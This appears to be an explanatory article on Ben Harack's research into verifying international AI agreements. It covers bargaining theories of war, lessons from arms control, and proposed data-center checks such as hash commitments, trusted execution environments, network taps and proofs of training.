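# Ben Harack on verifying international AI agreements

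## Who Ben Harack is and why he links AI with war

Ben Harack is a researcher in international relations at the University of Oxford who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) could set off a world war and how states could prevent one. Much of his recent work concerns verification, which is any process the parties to an agreement use to assess whether the others are complying. Harack was the lead author of *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), written with Trager and colleagues. The paper concludes that states could check many AI agreements, some with today's hardware and others after a few years of serious preparation. Its 27 authors state that they do not all endorse every claim in it.

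Harack came to politics from engineering. He has degrees in computer science, mathematics, physics and psychology, and a master's in physics with a thesis on semiconductors, the materials used to make computer chips. He then spent a decade in Silicon Valley as a software engineer and engineering manager. The University of Oxford's profile *Benjamin Harack* lists the Human Diagnosis Project among his earlier projects. It is an effort by doctors and engineers to build an open system that maps the steps to help any patient. In mid-2026 Oxford still listed him as a doctoral (DPhil) student. He is also an affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group that studies the risks of AI and how governance can address them. He is connected to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a separate organization, through co-authors such as Ben Garfinkel, whom GovAI's page *Ben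 Garfinkel* names as executive director.

According to the Oxford Martin School's profile *Ben Harack*, he left software because he came to think that "controlling AI will probably become extraordinarily difficult as it becomes more powerful" and that the unchecked pursuit of such technologies could upend the global order, perhaps to the point of nuclear war. His research has mostly addressed the second concern, which is about governments.

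Before the verification report, Harack worked on a 2023 proposal for certifying how countries regulate civilian AI and contributed to a 2025 blueprint for developing advanced AI multinationally. In April 2025 he organized a workshop on AI, arms races and great power war for the American Political Science Association. That October he spoke to Oxford's International Relations Society. OxTalks' announcement of the talk, *International AI Verification and its Consequences for War, Peace, and Prosperity* (2025), linked the feasibility of agreements to whether states can tell if others are complying. Harack (2026) made the case in *AI Verification*, an April article in the online magazine Lawfare, starting from the political premise that "peace remains possible as long as it looks preferable to war." The program of a British international studies conference that June included his paper on the same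 theme.

### Two routes to war

That line comes from the theory that war is a failure of bargaining in which everyone loses, which Lake and Wan (2025) describe in *Paradigm Shift*. Fighting kills people and destroys wealth, so two states that could foresee the outcome would both do better to settle on roughly that outcome without fighting. The puzzle is why states sometimes can't reach such a settlement.

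In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon gave two classic explanations for why states go to war: they hide how strong and determined they are, and they cannot bind themselves to keep a deal once circumstances change. Delaney applies both to AI in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*. The argument about AI relies mostly on the second, known as the commitment problem. Powell (2006) traced several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power. A state that is about to become much stronger can promise to be generous later, but nothing will force it to keep the promise.

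Harack and colleagues think competition over AI could lead to war in two ways. One is through the cost of an arms race. An unconstrained race could consume resources that both sides would rather spend elsewhere, and a state may come to prefer one war now to paying for an armed peace indefinitely. Each side's purchases also alarm the other.

The other is preventive war, in which a state that expects to fall behind attacks while it still has a chance. Harack and his co-authors quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a nation about to acquire an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon might have reason to renounce it, to avoid provoking a desperate enemy into striking first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a similar reaction to superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the regime they call Mutual Assured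 AI Malfunction, rivals answer any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They present this as a form of deterrence modeled on nuclear deterrence, but it still depends on rivals being willing to attack.

### An illustration with numbers

Two states can end up in a war that both would rather avoid, as an example with invented figures shows. States A and B will divide a stake worth 100, but only after a coming shift in power. In a war, each side would lose 10 and the winner would take the whole stake. B would have a 50% chance of winning today but a 20% chance after the shift, because A is ahead in AI.

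If B fights now, it can expect half of 100, less 10, which is 40. If it waits, A will be able to get 80 less 10, or 70, by fighting, so A will never concede more than 30. B therefore attacks. A also expects only 40 from a war today, so both would do better with a binding split that gave B between 40 and 60. A would willingly promise B 45, but B knows that A would have no reason to keep the promise after the shift.

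If B's chance instead falls only to 40%, A could expect 60 less 10, or 50, from a later war, so it could concede as much as 50. That is more than the 40 B can expect from fighting today, so peace becomes possible, though not guaranteed, since A might bargain hard and offer less. The tipping point is a later chance of 30% for B, a drop of 20 points, which equals the two sides' combined losses from war. In this setup, B attacks whenever the shift will take more from it than those combined losses.

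So a limit on the shift can do what a promise about the split cannot.

### Bargaining over the sources of power

In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) built a model to examine why the rising state doesn't simply give up some of its future strength. Two states divide a territory in each of two periods, and war can break out in either. When they bargain only over territory, a large enough shift in power makes war unavoidable. The shift must be larger than in the illustration above, because the rising state can also compensate its rival in advance with land in the first period. If the declining state cares equally about both periods, war breaks out only when the rising state's chance of winning is set to more than double.

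Chadefaux then let the states also bargain over the resources that determine who would win a later war. When both sides are fully informed, the model has no equilibrium in which they fight, however large or fast the shift in power would have been. A state that hands over capabilities now can demand less later, so the other state doesn't have to rely on its promises.

His history includes deals over weapons, but the case that matters most for AI concerned coal and steel, which were essential for waging war. After the Second World War, France and West Germany joined their neighbors in placing both under a common High Authority, which could monitor production and fine those who broke the rules. It could not physically force a state to comply, but as Chadefaux points out, monitoring alone gave early warning, and a sustained breach of such precise rules would have signaled hostile intent. Germany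 could keep growing without suddenly gaining a military lead over France.

Harack and colleagues apply this to AI, citing Chadefaux. They would rather have states bargain over chips, chip supply chains and the creation of AI models than over how armies later use the finished systems, partly because nobody yet knows how much AI will matter militarily. An agreement about how AI is made should hold up in more of the possible outcomes than one about particular weapons.

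Chadefaux's argument doesn't apply cleanly to AI. In explaining why war might still occur, he notes that a state cannot hand over know-how as it hands over ships. He replies that know-how mostly works by multiplying material strength, so a state can still lower its power by cutting the material part. He suggests a formula of the type M^a × I^(1−a), where M stands for material capabilities and I for immaterial ones. But the faster know-how grows, the larger the material cuts must be. If a is one half, a state whose algorithms became four times as good would have to cut its chips to a quarter to keep its power constant. A fixed cap on chips would therefore limit a state's power less each year as its algorithms improved, and Harack and his co-authors assume that algorithms may improve fast.

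Some capabilities also can't be divided into small steps, so a state would have to concede either too much or too little. Chadefaux's example is a first nuclear weapon, and superintelligence would be another if it arrived in a single step. Some sources of power also produce wealth, and he doubts that China would slow its economic growth merely to reassure its neighbors. AI chips are much more like economic growth than like battleships, because they provide both income and military strength. In the version of his model where the same goods provide both benefits and strength, war can become possible again if the two states value the future differently.

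### What a limit needs: checking and enforcement

Even a limit that both states want does little for B if B cannot see whether A is keeping to it. Harack and colleagues call the state that tries to show its compliance the Prover, and the state or international body that assesses it the Verifier. Under a mutual agreement, each state is both. A Verifier can use satellites and spies to partly check compliance without the Prover's help, but these reveal little about what a computer is calculating. Delaney likewise observes that outsiders can estimate the size of a data center from above but have far more trouble learning which algorithms it is running.

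Verification for AI mostly means checking compute, a term that covers both the specialized chips and the calculations they do. Developers use compute for training, which creates a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model. A limit on the shift in power might restrict either. Harack says that to keep the peace, a state might have to prove, for example, that it is not turning its civilian AI resources to military use or that it is not building a superintelligence.

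Information that shows a state is complying with an agreement can also expose its secrets or weak points, a problem that Harack and his co-authors call the transparency-security tradeoff. If an army depends on its AI chips, a full list of their locations would help inspectors count them but also help an enemy attack them. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security apparatus would help foreign powers attack his regime. A state may therefore refuse inspection even if it hasn't broken the rule that the inspectors came to check.

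Suppose A and B solve all this and agree on a limit that leaves B with a 40% chance of winning, but A then breaks the limit and heads for the original 20%. If B finds out at once, it can fight for an expected 30. That is the most A would concede later, so B's threat of war is still believable, but only just. If B finds out when its chance is already down to 30%, fighting is worth 20, which is less than B might still get by giving way, so knowing about the breach no longer helps much. B needs early warning and some way to punish A for cheating, preferably one short of war. If B expects to have neither, the limit is just another promise, and B again has reason to attack at the start.

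Harack and colleagues reach the same conclusion through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation if each can detect cheating and expects the other to punish it. Even fairly impatient players can cooperate if detection and response are fast. They concentrate on verification but say that states will also need enforcement.

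### Would AI shift power fast enough?

All of this assumes that power will shift far enough, and soon enough, to be worth a war. Many people doubt that AI will cause such a shift. Delaney thinks that if only one country developed superintelligence, it would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. One reader who had looked into the question replied that he put the chance at less than 10%, because almost none of the imagined weapons would reliably defeat a nuclear-armed opponent. Another expected rivals to experience AI more like the gradual spread of computers through the military than like the arrival of the atomic bomb. In the bargaining model, a gradual shift is less dangerous because states can adjust their deals as power changes.

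This objection is strong because of nuclear weapons. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2025), the two Carnegie Endowment scholars argue that AI can confer only limited dominance while nuclear states keep a secure second strike, the ability to answer any attack with a devastating one. The illustration supports their argument. If the cost of war rises from 10 to 40 for each side, B can expect only 10 from fighting now, while A could concede up to 60 after the shift, so B waits. But if A's AI could disarm B outright, so that B had no chance of winning later and a war cost A nothing, A would not need to concede anything, and B would prefer to fight now, even in a ruinous war worth only 10.

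The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI could defeat a second strike. Harack and his co-authors say only that there is "no guarantee" that nuclear deterrence will keep working as it has, which is a reason to prepare but quite a weak reason to expect war.

Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than what the technology does. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that shape the pressure for a preventive strike. The newsletter Import AI, covering a later version of the study from the research organization RAND, summarized it as saying that AI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. A government that expected a fast shift in power could attack even if the actual shift was slow.

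In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarizes a model he built with Alexandre Debs, in which most large shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If rivals can see those investments perfectly, the state knows they would attack, so it does not invest and peace always holds. Preventive war over such investments can happen only when a state is unsure what its rival is doing. This is probably the best theoretical support for Harack's interest in verification, although peace in the model depends on a constant threat of attack. In practice, though, a government that learns more about a rival's AI may become more frightened, as Delaney points out.

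Skeptics can add that states have rarely struck first out of fear. Chadefaux answers a version of this point by saying that such wars may be rare because states bargain over power before the danger builds up. That may be true, but such wars would also be rare if shifts in power seldom justified fighting, and we can't tell which explanation is right by counting wars.

Harack treats the danger as uncertain. The description of his 2025 APSA workshop, *International Politics of AI*, introduces a drastic reordering of military power with the words "More speculatively". In Lawfare, he writes that superintelligence's worst dangers are permanent loss of human control and permanent military advantage for one state, and that their likelihood is unknown. The arms-race route to war requires weaker assumptions, because two rivals can become hostile through competitive spending on a technology that never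 gives either of them a decisive lead.

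## Which AI agreements he thinks can be verified, and the lessons of arms control

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not yet check compliance with agreements limiting what a rival's data centers compute, the kind of AI agreement most relevant to preventing war. They base this on a comparison of five families of agreement under deliberately difficult conditions. They consider only agreements whose breach would leave evidence that another state could in principle find but might well miss. This excludes promises about intentions, which no evidence could settle, and promises that anyone can see fulfilled, such as a cash payment.

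### Four pessimistic assumptions

On the technical side, Harack and colleagues assume that developers can train a large model across many scattered data centers almost as efficiently as in one, and that algorithms may improve quickly, letting the same chips yield far more capable AI. On the political side, they assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may apply detailed rules even to that work.

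The technical assumptions greatly increase the amount of hardware a Verifier has to watch. Satellites could spot the training site for a large model if it had to be one enormous facility, and a state's willingness to pay for such a site would also be a clue. But if training can be spread out, as Google has already done by training a Gemini model across several data centers, a cheater could split a forbidden project into a thousand small jobs that each look harmless. Faster algorithms would make even small jobs dangerous. The political assumptions rule out any check that works by exposing secrets. Harack and colleagues also suppose that a Prover will cheat whenever it can get away with it.

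A scheme that survives the four listed difficulties should also work in easier conditions, though it might be more elaborate and expensive than necessary. If it can detect a project scattered over many small sites, it can detect one at a single large site, and if it protects an intelligence agency's secrets, it should protect a company's. This reasoning covers only those four difficulties. Verification still requires governments to want it and engineers to build hardware that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues are hopeful about the engineering.

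### Five families of agreement

The table gives their verdicts on one example from each family, and on two from regulation, where the verdicts on data centers and weapons differ greatly.

| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
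| Pool resources | Work toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to dangerous computations | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules on data center computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" on transfers concern what happens after delivery. A state that receives research can often test it by repeating the work, but it can hardly tell whether the sender withheld anything. The sender worries that the receiver will copy the knowledge, resell it or use it for military purposes. Better digital tools would ease these worries only a little, so the verdict on transfers stays the same after five years.

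Sharing nuclear control technology has depended on trust. The United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, which stop unauthorized people from using a nuclear weapon. When Washington considered sharing nuclear control technology with Pakistan, the Pakistani government feared that the devices might let the United States block the use of Pakistan's arsenal, and nobody could settle the doubt. A country that imports AI chips could likewise suspect hidden modifications. A supplier that rents out computing over the internet keeps control of the hardware, but the customer must trust the supplier not to cut off access.

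Harack thinks agreements to pool resources can clearly be verified, because states normally design joint institutions to show members where their contributions go. Europe's postwar coal and steel authority did this even for industries central to war. One exception is an agreement to build the most dangerous AI only in a single joint project. Each state would need proof that nobody was building it elsewhere, which would require rules on everyone's data centers, and states cannot yet verify compliance with such rules.

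Harack helped write a plan for a less demanding kind of pooling, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (November 2025). Charles Martinet led the work, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio took part. Harack explained the plan to his Oxford department, DPIR, in *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project*. He says mid-sized economies must choose between depending on the most advanced AI from the United States or China, which erodes their sovereignty, and doing without it, which leaves them weaker than their peers. None of them can compete alone, but he thinks a group could, partly because more than 80% of top AI researchers come from these countries.

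He also believes that war would be less likely with a neutral third group than in a world split between two AI powers. That may be true if the group stays neutral, but a third leading developer could become another competitor in the race. Compliance with the blueprint would be fairly easy to verify because its members would be checking on partners rather than rivals.

Emergency agreements are harder. States would have to detect dangerous computations, warn each other and perhaps shut systems down. Detection needs much the same access to computations as regulation, so it isn't possible now but could become so later. Warnings depend on states being honest, and the Soviet Union tried to keep even the Chernobyl meltdown secret. Shutdown faces the worst political problem, because a switch that can stop a dangerous AI can also cripple a rival in wartime. If a few states can veto the switch's use,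 as in the UN Security Council, it may never be used.

Rules on data center computations change the most, from unverifiable when Harack and colleagues wrote to verifiable in the future. Satellites and spies cannot reliably check such rules. But AI chips are physical objects in limited supply, and states could equip data centers so that an owner can later prove what its chips did without exposing the data. The rules were unverifiable at the time of writing because no such system existed.

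Rules about using models are harder to verify than rules about creating them. People use models in many places, often with private data. Even a little use could help someone design a biological weapon, so a Verifier would have to examine a large share of all use. Once copies of a model have spread widely, people can modify them with so little computing that full control is nearly impossible. An agreement could therefore cover what happens in inspected data centers and still miss much of what people do with AI.

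Limits on AI weapons are hard to verify because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy defeat it. A state might let inspectors confirm that the AI in a drone cannot fire by itself, but the state could alter the drone afterward or have a distant computer send the order to fire. A state could instead log how its weapons behaved and submit the logs for review, perhaps years later. That takes little new technology, but human reviewers would learn about the state's operations, and it would be extremely difficult to get a computer to judge whether an attack was lawful instead.

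### Certifying countries instead of companies

These verdicts assume that the Verifier examines a state's activities directly. Trager, Harack and colleagues had earlier proposed a less intrusive approach for civilian AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions rather than companies, judging whether each country had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them on its AI industry.

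They modeled it on aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports, and publishes the results. It leaves enforcement to governments. The United States, for example, can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. If a country breaks key shipping standards, foreign ports may detain its vessels. The Financial Action Task Force checks states' laws against money laundering and whether they enforce them.

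Certified countries could refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries and stop selling them advanced chips. Harack calls this the basic form of enforcement in his slides *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (2024). In the strong form, a country must put the trade restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. States usually hope that others will bear the cost of enforcing a rule, but here they would have to act together to avoid enforcing it. Harack also lists as an advantage that no treaty is needed. The threat works only if most large markets join, and Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods.

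Certification is indirect verification, because a national regulator stands between the Verifier and the companies. Verifiers are likely to want direct checks because they give more reliable information, while Provers are likely to prefer indirect ones because they protect secrets. But the regulator works for the state whose honesty may be in doubt. Certification therefore suits safety rules that a government wants its own companies to follow, but it would do little to reassure a rival about a secret military project.

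Trager and colleagues chose to start with civilian AI partly because private companies led the field. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with roughly $3 billion from the US government. Trager and colleagues also thought arms control would be slow, and hoped that civilian rules would help test ideas for military ones.

### What earlier treaties needed

How much cooperation a treaty needs depends partly on what outsiders can already see. The naval agreements of the early 20th century, such as those from the Washington Naval Conference, included no cooperative checks because governments thought a growing fleet was impossible to hide. Nuclear arms control also relied on each side's own satellites and intelligence until 1987. A large data center is about as hard to hide as a fleet, but outsiders cannot see what it is computing.

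This changed in 1987 with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles. The treaty relied on inspectors at sensitive sites. Researchers had already worked on verification tools at significant scale for many years, and American and Soviet technical teams built and tested some nuclear verification methods together. The two governments also had to discuss at length what inspectors could see and do. A memorandum on carrying out the inspections dates from December 1989.

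Such rules can be very detailed. For example, nuclear inspectors may be allowed to weigh an object or measure its outside while a cover hides the rest. The 1991 START treaty on strategic weapons had a verification protocol of about 500 pages. It also required each side to broadcast its missile test data openly so that the other could receive it. An AI treaty could similarly include requirements solely to make verification easier, such as a limit on how many complicated declarations a state may submit at once.

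None of this made cheating impossible. Secretary of State George Shultz testified in 1988 that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," but judged the INF Treaty's layers of checks good enough. Harack and colleagues draw the lesson that work on AI verification has to start before leaders want a treaty, because the tools will take years to build.

States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. Yet they accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without any verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. President Nixon reportedly said, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Effective checks would also have required gathering information about civilian biotechnology companies, possibly including trade secrets, because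 defensive and offensive work are hard to tell apart.

AI combines the difficulties of chemical and biological arms control. If hidden violations could shift military power, states will probably insist on strong verification, as they did for chemical weapons. But companies and armies can use the same chips and models, so checks would threaten commercial secrets, as they did in biology. An AI treaty without verification, like the biological convention, would be plausible only if governments came to think that AI mattered little for their security.

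### What inspectors can and cannot do

States will probably object less to inspections of data centers than of missile bases, because an inspector walking through a data center can see the layout, machines and cables that need checking but not the data. This is true only if states keep weapons and other sensitive equipment elsewhere, so Harack and colleagues advise them to separate such equipment from data centers now.

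Inspections are easier if states first declare what they have, because the Verifier can then check the declaration against the facts. Harack and colleagues thank the researcher Mauricio Baker for this point. They also note that nuclear agreements used extensive inspection and monitoring of buildings, equipment and personnel, citing Baker's 2023 study *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. They want to adapt those methods to data centers.

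At the start of an agreement, inspectors would confirm that a data center contained the declared hardware and nothing else. They would return to check small parts of it when the owner repaired or replaced machines, or when the Verifier demanded a visit. They could also make random checks, in case some chip activity can be examined only on site.

Inspectors could not examine every chip often. Nvidia alone shipped about 3.76 million data center chips in 2023, and inspecting even one AI data center in detail might be a substantial task. Inspectors would have to rely on seals and sensors to detect any tampering between visits.

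Random checks let a small team cover a lot of hardware. To use invented figures, suppose a state has tampered with 1% of the 100,000 chips at a site. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99^300). If the state has altered only 10 chips, the chance falls to about 3%. Ten chips are far too few to train a leading model, but if algorithms improve as fast as Harack and colleagues assume, smaller and smaller violations will matter and inspectors will need larger samples.

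### The pessimistic reading

Harack and colleagues acknowledge a much bleaker reading of this history, in which states have never significantly restrained a strategically important military technology that had no substitute. States negotiated over biological and chemical weapons while nuclear weapons remained the leading strategic technology. The Cold War agreements on nuclear weapons only somewhat restrained a huge buildup. Even the INF Treaty fits this reading, since both countries kept other nuclear missiles.

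They reply that revolutionary technologies have sometimes led governments to examine controls that were unthinkable in other eras, and that the world has changed enough to make previously infeasible proposals possible. This reply is weak, because governments can examine controls without accepting them.

They argue more convincingly elsewhere that advances in cryptography now allow a state to prove many facts without revealing the information behind them. The supply of advanced chips also depends on a few companies, such as the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, so states have an obvious place to start controlling and counting chips. Both points help much more if earlier agreements failed because states could not check them than if states valued the weapons too highly to give them up.

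The chemical and nuclear cases suggest that poor verification can delay an agreement that states would otherwise accept, but that states will keep their most valuable weapons even when they can verify some limits on them. If AI becomes as important as Harack fears, it will probably resemble the nuclear case, and states will be more willing to accept limits on particular kinds of AI development than to give up military uses of AI.

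## How the proposed checks on data centers would work

Harack and colleagues base their checks on AI chips because data, algorithms and skilled staff, which AI developers also need, are much harder to control. Anyone who holds data can copy it, and proving that no copy exists is extremely hard. A state could control algorithms only by controlling the people who know them. Staff could tell a Verifier about violations, but a state could keep those who know too much away from interviews. A state would also struggle to prove that it had no secret team elsewhere.

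Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) adds that the computing used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and that the large sites where this training happens are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The limited supply of chips also makes it easier for a state to show that it is not running a secret project. In a hypothetical case, a state that owns a million chips and can account for the work of 950,000 has at most 50,000 left for such a project. This calculation fails if the state also makes chips in secret.

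Satellites show how large a data center is but not what it is computing, because the same chips can run a chatbot or train a military model. Data on electricity use can help reveal a site that a state never declared. Spies sometimes learn more, but a government that publicizes their findings may expose how it got them.

### Proving what the chips did

Harack and colleagues call the scheme's goal verifiable confidential computing, which means that nobody else can see what the owner of the chips computes, but the owner can later prove exactly and completely what it was. Completeness is the hard part, because the owner has to show that the chips did nothing else. No system yet achieves this goal, but Harack and colleagues think states could come close by combining several existing techniques.

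When a Prover wants to show that one of its data centers obeys a rule, both sides first inspect the building and its machines, then install seals, cameras and other sensors. These can detect tampering with a machine without revealing what its chips are calculating.

Next, the two sides set up a controlled boundary, or digital perimeter, so that no data can cross unnoticed. In the simplest version, an air gap, the site has no outside connection and couriers bring in encrypted files. Otherwise, devices on the network can record everything that enters or leaves, or encrypt all outgoing data with two keys, one from each state, so that neither state can read a copied file without the other's help. The Verifier can't tell from the boundary alone whether the Prover is complying, since it may see that data left without knowing what the data meant.

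The hardware inside the boundary then issues cryptographic commitments to the code, inputs and outputs. It uses a hash function H, which turns any file x into a short string H(x). It is extremely difficult to recover the file from the string or to find a different file that gives the same string. The Verifier receives H(x) immediately, while the Prover keeps x. If the Prover later produces a file y, both sides compute H(y), and if it equals H(x), they can be confident that y is the original. The Prover could use several hash functions in parallel in case one turns out to be flawed.

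A matching string proves only that a file has not changed, not that the file describes what the chips did. To confirm that, the Verifier relies on having seen how the hardware generates commitments and on knowing that nobody has altered the hardware since. Much of the scheme's credibility therefore depends on physical inspection and monitoring, even though its most novel parts are mathematical.

Later, the Prover encrypts the real data and sends it to a neutral data center. Both states inspect and monitor this facility, which would ideally be in a third country, and in normal operation nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. Machines there check the data against the commitments. If the Prover has altered a file, the strings will not match, and if it has withheld one, a commitment will have no matching file.

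The Verifier's tests then run on the data. Harack gives two reasons for keeping parts of these tests secret. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a Prover that knew the questions could prepare a model to pass them while violating the rule's purpose. But the Prover has reason to fear that a secret test is a spying tool. Harack and colleagues would let both sides review the code before it runs and let the Prover run its own tests on the hidden parts. They also suggest that published tests could help check what the secret ones do. Whether this would fully solve the problem is an open research question.

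Finally, the neutral data center releases only the agreed result, such as whether the data complied with the rule, and deletes the data without either side having seen the other's secrets.

Parts of the proposed checks already work. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed how organizations could inspect code together and then run it on data that each wanted to keep private. The three were partners, so the demonstration did not test how well the method would work between rival states.

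Zero-knowledge proofs would be more elegant. They prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the Verifier would not need access to the underlying data. Harack and colleagues judged that these proofs require far too much computation to use at scale, and thought it unclear whether they could be used to answer all, or even most, of the questions that governing AI raises.

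### Two sources of commitments

The commitments could come from features that some AI chips already have, or from new devices on the network between machines.

The chip features are known as confidential computing. They build on attestation, which lets a device prove to outsiders that it is, for example, a real Nvidia chip with the latest security updates, according to the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. Confidential computing adds a protected area inside the chip, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and lets outsiders verify which code is running there. The chip encrypts sensitive data whenever that data is outside a protected area, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

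States could start using this method soonest because Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already include these features. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but would not assume that it could protect state secrets from a major power.

The network method doesn't require the Prover's chips to have special features, so it could also cover older ones. A device on the cables keeps a full copy of the traffic for the Prover and sends commitments to the Verifier. Harack and colleagues would place these devices at the edge of each pod, a unit of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together, because the chips inside a pod exchange too much data for the devices to record it all. Nvidia, for example, already builds a rack-sized machine with 72 chips. If neither state trusts the other's device, each could install its own and a third party could add another. An alarm would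 then go off if their commitments differed.

This hardware did not exist when they wrote. The engineering firm Amodo is now building a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, which it describes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a similar design in which taps capture evidence of the work and several different trusted systems later repeat the calculations. Using more than one system makes it less likely that a single compromised machine will decide the result.

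A state could run both methods at once. A cheater would then have to defeat two systems that depend on different hardware.

### Why not add new features to the chips?

Many researchers have proposed building new verification features into AI chips. The features would sit where the calculations happen and would be hard for ordinary users to remove. They could also enforce a rule directly, for instance by requiring a license before a chip will run at full power.

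Harack and colleagues think it would be very hard to prove that such a chip contains nothing else. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and the only known way to map them all involves stripping away its layers one by one, which destroys the chip. A clean result for one chip also doesn't prove that the next one is clean, because nobody knows how to show that two advanced chips are identical. Inspectors could watch the chips being made instead, but companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, along with their governments, would fight to protect their trade secrets. New chips would also take years to replace those already in use.

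Devices elsewhere in the data center can be much simpler. Because they perform narrow tasks, many could use older kinds of chips, which inspectors can examine without destroying or which rival states could make together. These chips are slower, and it is not yet clear whether they can keep up with the fastest AI networks.

The same objection applies to the confidential computing that chips already offer. A Chinese agency using it would have to trust secret keys inside an American-designed chip that it can't fully inspect. Network devices reduce the need for this trust but don't remove it, because Harack and colleagues still want confidential computing in the neutral data center, where the tests run. But the two states would have far fewer chips to watch there and could watch them much more closely.

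### Checking a training run

Suppose two states agree not to train any model with more than a certain amount of compute, or on data that could help someone build a biological weapon. The Prover begins with a training plan, which lists the data, the algorithm, the settings and the starting weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). Anyone with the complete plan and enough compute could rebuild the same model, apart from small differences caused by the hardware.

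During a model's training, the Prover keeps a training transcript, a record that includes the data and successive versions of the weights. It then needs a proof of training, which is evidence that the transcript produced the model.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system in three parts. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. Developers would keep enough records to prove how training had led to each snapshot. Governments would monitor the chip supply so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. Harack and colleagues call this proposal the primary inspiration for much of their work, but they don't rely on the snapshots because chips can't yet save them. They get their evidence from commitments instead, and they also want to let the Verifier check the plan before training starts.

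One way to test a transcript is to repeat the training between two saved versions of the weights and see whether the result matches the later version. If a run consisted of 1,000 equal stretches, repeating ten would take about 1% of the original computing. The Verifier must also know that the starting weights were truly random, because otherwise a supposedly new model might continue an earlier, undeclared run. Random hardware differences complicate the comparison, and Harack and colleagues call for urgent work on making training exactly repeatable.

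A proof of training shows how the Prover trained a model, but not everything the model can do. For example, a model might work out something dangerous from harmless scientific texts. The Verifier would therefore check the training plan, confirm that the Prover followed it, and then test the finished model.

The Verifier can do some of this before, during or after training.

| When | What the Verifier gains | What it costs |
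|---|---|---|
| Before | Can stop a forbidden run from starting | Sees only the plan, not the resulting model |
| During | Can halt training if a dangerous ability appears | Tests must be fast, cheap and automatic |
| After | Has nearly all the evidence and time for thorough tests | The forbidden model may already exist |

To check a plan beforehand, the states could keep the chips locked until the plan passes and the Prover receives a license. Running tests on the Prover's machines during training would give the Prover a better chance of learning what the tests contain, but sending each version of a large model to another site for testing would slow the work.

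A Prover with military secrets may prefer checks long after training, when the information is less sensitive. But in the bargaining account of war, a state needs to learn of a breach while it can still respond, so a check that comes a year late may be of little use. States could reduce this problem by having the hardware lock the finished model with a key from each side. The Prover could not use the model until it passed the check, and would have a strong reason to cooperate because it had already paid for the training. But this would let the Verifier delay a rival's work, so the Prover might well refuse.

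### Checking a sample

Once people start using a model, there may be far too many records to check every one. Harack and colleagues suggest that the Verifier check a random selection, chosen only after the hardware has issued its commitments. By then the Prover can no longer change the records without someone noticing.

If 1% of the committed records break the rule, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, just as with the tampered chips earlier. Computers can check many more records than inspectors can check chips. If only one record in 10,000 breaks the rule, 30,000 random checks give about the same chance.

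This assumes that the test detects every violation in the records checked. If it detects only half of them, the chance of catching a 1% violation with 300 checks falls to about 78%. The Verifier could make up for that by checking 600 records, but no sample is large enough if each piece of a forbidden project looks harmless on its own.

### When software cannot decide

Some questions may need human judgment, especially while automatic tests are immature. Harack and colleagues would allow human assessors to examine selected data inside the neutral data center, with the Prover's consent, and report only a verdict of compliant or non-compliant. This has some precedent, since Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine their source code at tightly controlled sites.

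A human assessor's memory can't be wiped like a computer's, so states might ban former assessors from working for governments or leading AI companies for some years. In an extreme case, assessors might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations but possibly worth it to save an important agreement. People also can't read through a huge training data set, so they would be more useful for judging short documents, such as a company's rules for how customers may use a model.

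### If a party leaves the agreement

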